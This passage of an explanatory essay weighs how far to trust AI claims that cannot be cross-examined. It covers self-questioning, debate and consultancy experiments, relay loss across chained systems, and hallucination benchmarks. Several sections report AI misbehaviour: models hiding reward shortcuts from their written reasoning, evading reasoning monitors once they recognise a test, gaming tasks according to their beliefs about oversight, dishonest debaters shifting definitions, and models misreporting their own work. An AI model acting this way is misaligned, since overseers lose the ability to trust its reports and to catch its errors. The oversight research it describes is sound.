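In one case, the examinee claimed that Hera was the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asked directly who the god of marriage was, the examinee named Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the original claim.

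The researchers tested the method on several sets of questions with known answers. On one set of about 1,000, the ChatGPT of the time answered only 46% correctly. When it then questioned itself about each answer three times and took the majority verdict, it caught 84% of the false ones, and 87% of the answers it rejected were false. Asking the model whether it was sure caught only 36% of the false ones. These figures imply that about 82% of the answers that survived questioning were right, compared with 46% of all its answers.

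The examination failed when the examinee's mistakes were consistent with each other. One model gave the number of corners on an octahedron as eight, when it is six. When questioned, it gave the same number and added a supporting detail. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that in about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one question falsely. Lawyers have the same trouble with an honest witness whose mistaken story is consistent.

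The method did better with deliberate falsehoods. When the researchers told ChatGPT to make up wrong answers, the examiner rejected 87% to 99% of them, compared with 76% to 84% of the model's ordinary mistakes. But the researchers don't seem to have told the examinee to keep up the lie under questioning, so the result is weak evidence about a model that is trying to deceive. The models are also long out of date. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make won't necessarily contradict each other.

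### Setting two models against each other

A driver who knows nothing about brakes may not know what to ask. AI debate is meant to solve this by giving him an expert on each side. One model argues that the pads are worn, another argues that they aren't, and he judges which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do.

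The latest large test with human judges supports the idea, though not strongly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one. Those in the debate condition then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

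| Judges | What they saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate between two models | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One model, which they could question | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One model, which it could question | 84.4% | 76.6% |

Debate made people significantly more accurate, but only compared with a low starting point. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, and 92 people guessing by coin toss would score at least 57.6% about one time in eleven. Chance could also explain the gap between the final scores for debate and for questioning one model. The better evidence for debate is that people's accuracy improved after it, but not after questioning one model.

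That second result is directly relevant to the driver. Researchers call it consultancy when a single model argues for an answer and a judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge. In human consultancies, where a person takes the model's place, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But consultancy experiments are harsher than everyday use, because the researchers tell the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. Questioning should be more useful with a chatbot that is usually trying to give the right answer. The experiments are a better guide when the driver has some reason to suspect that the chatbot isn't.

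Having another model do the questioning can also reduce accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 became significantly less accurate after questioning a stronger model, though its decline after debates could have been chance. GPT-5.2 improved after debates, and Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. A check by another AI is therefore useful only if that AI is good at checking.

Asking several copies of one model adds less than it seems to, for the same reason that a second passenger's account adds little to the first's. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. The researchers gave some judges false background beliefs and let the panels discuss each case. On single-model panels, outnumbered judges who were right changed their answers more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong. Mixed-model panels showed the opposite pattern.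 With people, pooling separate answers and giving more weight to confident ones worked best, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%, while discussion after the debate added nothing.

Debate helps most reliably when the debaters can see something the judge can't, such as a document they can quote. Without that advantage, it hasn't consistently beaten letting the judge answer alone. Other designs may do better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can verify, and reports an average accuracy gain of 12.9%. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight. Debate did best, but all four worked less well as the system being examined grew stronger. If that continues, people will learn the least from questioning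 the strongest systems, which are the ones they most need to question.

Debate also has its own cross-examination rule. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes work at OpenAI on a trick in which dishonest debaters make a vague claim and decide later what it meant. Suppose a model argues that the driver's brake pads are "worn". Its opponent shows that they are still well above the legal minimum, and the model replies that it only meant they were no longer new. The rule lets the opponent question a copy of the model from the point when it first made the claim. That copy hasn't seen the later argument, so it can't adjust its definition in response. If it says that "worn" means below the legal minimum, the judge can see that the model has changed its definition.

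A saved copy of a model lets a court question the model as it was when it made a claim. This is the clearest case of an AI claim being easier to probe than a human one, because no court can do the same with a person. Raleigh would have needed to question Cobham as he was on the day he made the accusation, before Cobham had any reason to retract or repeat it.

### When probing gives the wrong answer

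Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Training can change this written reasoning without changing what the model does, so reading it may not be better than cross-examination, even though no lawyer can read a witness's thoughts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a clear example from a small training run that was not part of any product. A penalty for shortcuts, or ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, also applied by accident to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

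Anyone who judged this model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. Suppose it took shortcuts on 20% of tasks at first (an invented figure) and never mentioned a shortcut it hadn't taken. Among tasks where its reasoning mentioned no shortcut, it would have taken one in about 3%. Google's two increases would raise that to about 11%. Clean reasoning would still have been evidence that the model hadn't taken a shortcut, but much weaker evidence than before.

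This was one small run, so the size of the effect may not apply to other models. The cause is fairly clear, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

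Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In separate research, OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task itself. It notes that this reasoning is harmless in itself, but that a model needs it to get around monitoring, and that it may stop appearing legibly in what the model writes.

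A model that recognises an artificial scenario as a test may still behave exactly as it would elsewhere. But there is some evidence that behaviour depends on who the model thinks is watching. *Why do models task game* reports that in one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, task gaming depended partly on the model's beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader was.

This matters very little for the driver, because a chatbot has no obvious reason to answer questions about brakes differently in a test. It matters much more for claims about the system's own conduct, such as that it ran every safety check on a piece of software. Anyone verifying that claim should look at the record of what the system ran instead of asking it whether it is sure. Good behaviour in response to an obvious test question deserves less weight than the same behaviour in work that gave no sign of being examined.

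### Saved answers and claims that no judge can check

Some AI claims can't be probed. Suppose the driver kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but the company has since withdrawn the model. Like a declarant who has died, the model can no longer be questioned, so neither the procedure that Cohen and colleagues describe nor the cross-examination rule in debate can be used.

A withdrawn model differs from a dead mechanic in two important ways. The company may have kept a copy, in which case somebody could in principle question exactly the same model, and a court or regulator could ask for that. Results from tests of the model also outlast it, while a dead mechanic seldom leaves behind anything comparable. If researchers tested the model on thousands of questions about cars before its withdrawal, those results still describe the source of the driver's answer.

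The person who kept a screenshot may also have picked it from several conversations. Suppose the model names the brakes as the cause of this noise in 30% of conversations. Someone who wants that answer and asks in five separate conversations has an 83% chance of getting it at least once. A full log would show the other answers, which the screenshot leaves out. Part of the reason to discount the screenshot is therefore distrust of the person who kept it, just as mock jurors distrusted a prosecutor who had chosen not to call a witness.

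A different problem arises when people could question a claim forever without learning whether it is true. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call one version the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents a long, complex argument for a false conclusion. The argument contains an error, but neither debater can find it, and the honest debater can only say that there must be one. A dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge cannot tell the two situations apart.

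Researchers can't easily measure how often this happens, because they need to know the right answer to score a debate. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of an AI-written report on science that its readers don't understand. The readers can't tell whether the report is correct, so they can't give the system useful feedback.

But a claim can be easy to check even when it is too hard for any human to judge. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a form that a proof-checking program can read, the program verifies every step. Readers need to trust the program and check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they don't need to trust the model. It would be a mistake to discount such a proof because nobody could follow the model's reasoning.

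### Claims relayed through several systems

AI claims often pass through more than one system. A garage's assistant might diagnose the brakes, an insurer's software summarise the diagnosis, and a third system email the summary to the driver. This is the AI version of multiple hearsay, and the experiments on it disagree sharply about how much gets lost.

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass along short work briefs six times. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as names, deadlines and budgets. With a capable model at every step, at least 97% of the facts survived. With a very small model, 61% to 82% did, depending on the message format.

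*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) found much greater losses, even though it used a fairly capable model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in a short news story about a plan to renovate libraries, then passed the story along 100 times. On average, only about nine details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly.

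The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Zeng told each model to pass on the complete brief, while Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for "the important parts". In a study by Ruicheng Ao and colleagues, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Zeng argues that such drops happen when each stage transforms the content, or when the model is weak. So the number of systems in a chain matters less than what each one was supposed to do, and three systems that copy a diagnosis may do less damage than one that summarises it.

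Weak models can invent details as well as omit them, and invented details do the most harm to the value of a relayed report. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate news articles into another language and back 100 times. One article began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell and wrote off a car. After 100 round trips through Thai, the text described a small car that had received compensation for a collision with a rock, followed by an explosion. Stricter instructions and a setting that makes a model's wording less random both reduced the distortion. Few real claims go through 100 rounds of translation, but the example shows what invention looks like.

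Relaying a claim faithfully does not correct errors in it. Zeng replaced a name in some of the briefs with a wrong one halfway along the chain, and three steps later the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of cases. He ran this test only with the small model, and nothing else in the brief could have revealed the mistake. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a claim has been checked because several systems have passed it along.

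Losing hedges causes a subtler problem. If the garage's assistant wrote that the pads might be worn, and the email drops the "might", the driver will be too confident even though nothing else has changed. But relaying doesn't always make claims sound more certain. In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, ten texts about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten expressed nearly the same moderate level of confidence, so a reader could tell almost nothing from the final version's tone about how sure the original source had been.

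People don't seem to allow for this. Participants rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals, although they remembered fewer facts from them. Sevier's participants trusted a story less with each retelling, but they knew how many people it had passed through. Someone reading a smooth paragraph in an email can't tell how many systems have rewritten it. Listeners are less likely to discount relayed claims than any other AI claims discussed here, even though these are the most likely to need it. A label listing the systems that handled the text would help, and a link to the original would help more.

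### How large the discount should be

AI systems differ so much that discounting every unprobed claim by the same amount would be wrong for most of them. A uniform discount would still be the simplest policy, because it is easy to remember and requires no information about the system.

The research firm Artificial Analysis tests models on hard factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of a model's non-correct responses that were wrong answers rather than partial answers or none. In late 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. The firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

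These figures leave out how often the model answers correctly, so they don't give the chance that an answer is wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, and its overall score of 67 implies that it got about 12% wrong. It therefore guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, yet about 87% of the answers it gave were right. The table shows how much this matters for three invented systems given the same 100 questions.

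| System | Right answers | Guesses on the rest | Wrong answers | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 59% | 12 | 87% |
| B | 30 | 59% | 41 | 42% |
| C | 30 | 4% | 3 | 91% |

A and B have the same hallucination rate, but A's answers deserve far more trust. C answers far fewer questions correctly than A, but the answers it gives are slightly more reliable.

A listener who couldn't tell the systems apart would have to treat every answer as about 71% likely to be right, the average for all three. If she needed to be 80% sure before acting, she would ignore all of them, losing 110 right answers from A and C to avoid 15 wrong ones. If she needed to be only 60% sure, she would act on everything, including B's answers, most of which are wrong. If she had the systems' records, she could accept A and C and reject B in both cases. The records would show her which kind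 of source an answer comes from, as cross-examination did with the mechanics.

Records go out of date quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored just above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later the top score was 67, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. A discount that was right for the models of 2025 would be far too large for the best ones now.

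An independent test of an AI model also deserves more weight than the developer's own figures, because the developer has an obvious interest in the result. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate it published for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate, which may well be true.

The stakes affect how sure the driver needs to be, not how likely the chatbot is to be right, so he should not discount its claims more heavily just because a lot depends on them. If the chatbot says that his brakes are failing, a heavy discount would encourage him to keep driving, when even a 40% chance of bad brakes is plenty of reason to book an inspection. If it says that the brakes are fine, a 95% chance that it is right may still not be enough for driving on a mountain road. In both cases, he should estimate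 the probability as well as he can and then consider how bad a mistake would be.

An incentive to deceive affects the probability that a claim is true, and an ordinary track record may not reveal that effect. A model that answers 95% of trivia questions correctly could still misreport its own work if training rewarded it for appearing to succeed. Google's experiment and the research on gaming tasks both concern claims of this kind. Such claims should be discounted more than the model's general accuracy suggests until someone has compared many of the model's reports with what it did.

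### The case against a discount

The best argument against discounting AI claims is that people can test an AI system far more thoroughly than they can question a witness. Researchers can give one version of a model 10,000 questions with known answers, and every user of that version gets essentially the same source. No one has comparable test results for the bystander in the market who identifies a thief. Tribe objected to relying on track records because jurors need to know which record applies to a particular declarant. That is much easier to determine for a known version of a model.

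If a system's record is good enough, discounting its claims because it can't be questioned causes mistakes. Suppose a diagnostic system is right about 95 cars in 100, on faults like the driver's, and a mechanic who will answer any question is right about 80. A driver who prefers the mechanic because the mechanic can explain himself will be wrong four times as often. Questions might improve the mechanic's figure, but in Carro and colleagues' experiment people who questioned a persuasive model did no better than before, and the driver might do no better with a persuasive mechanic.

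A defender of the discount can fairly object that records never quite match the case at hand, but this justifies a discount in proportion to the mismatch, not one for every system that can't answer questions. The 95% might come from common cars and clear descriptions, while the driver has an unusual car and described the noise badly. He may also have used a different version of the system from the one researchers tested. The same objection applies to the mechanic, who may never have seen this car before either.

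The reply is much stronger when the tests themselves are in doubt. If a model can recognise an evaluation and has something to gain by doing well on it, 10,000 good answers could all share the same flaw. More tests of the same kind would not reveal it, so a person who relied on the record would be overconfident. This is a reason to be careful with claims about a model's own honesty or safety, but a poor reason to doubt what a well-tested system says about brake pads.

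The discount should depend mostly on what is known about the source, and much less on whether anyone can question it. If the driver knows which version answered, what he typed, and how accurate that version is on similar questions, he can use that measured accuracy without any further discount. If he has only a forwarded paragraph that says "AI confirmed the brakes are fine", he doesn't know which system wrote it, what somebody asked, or how many other answers that person threw away. He should give it very little weight and have someone look at the brakes.
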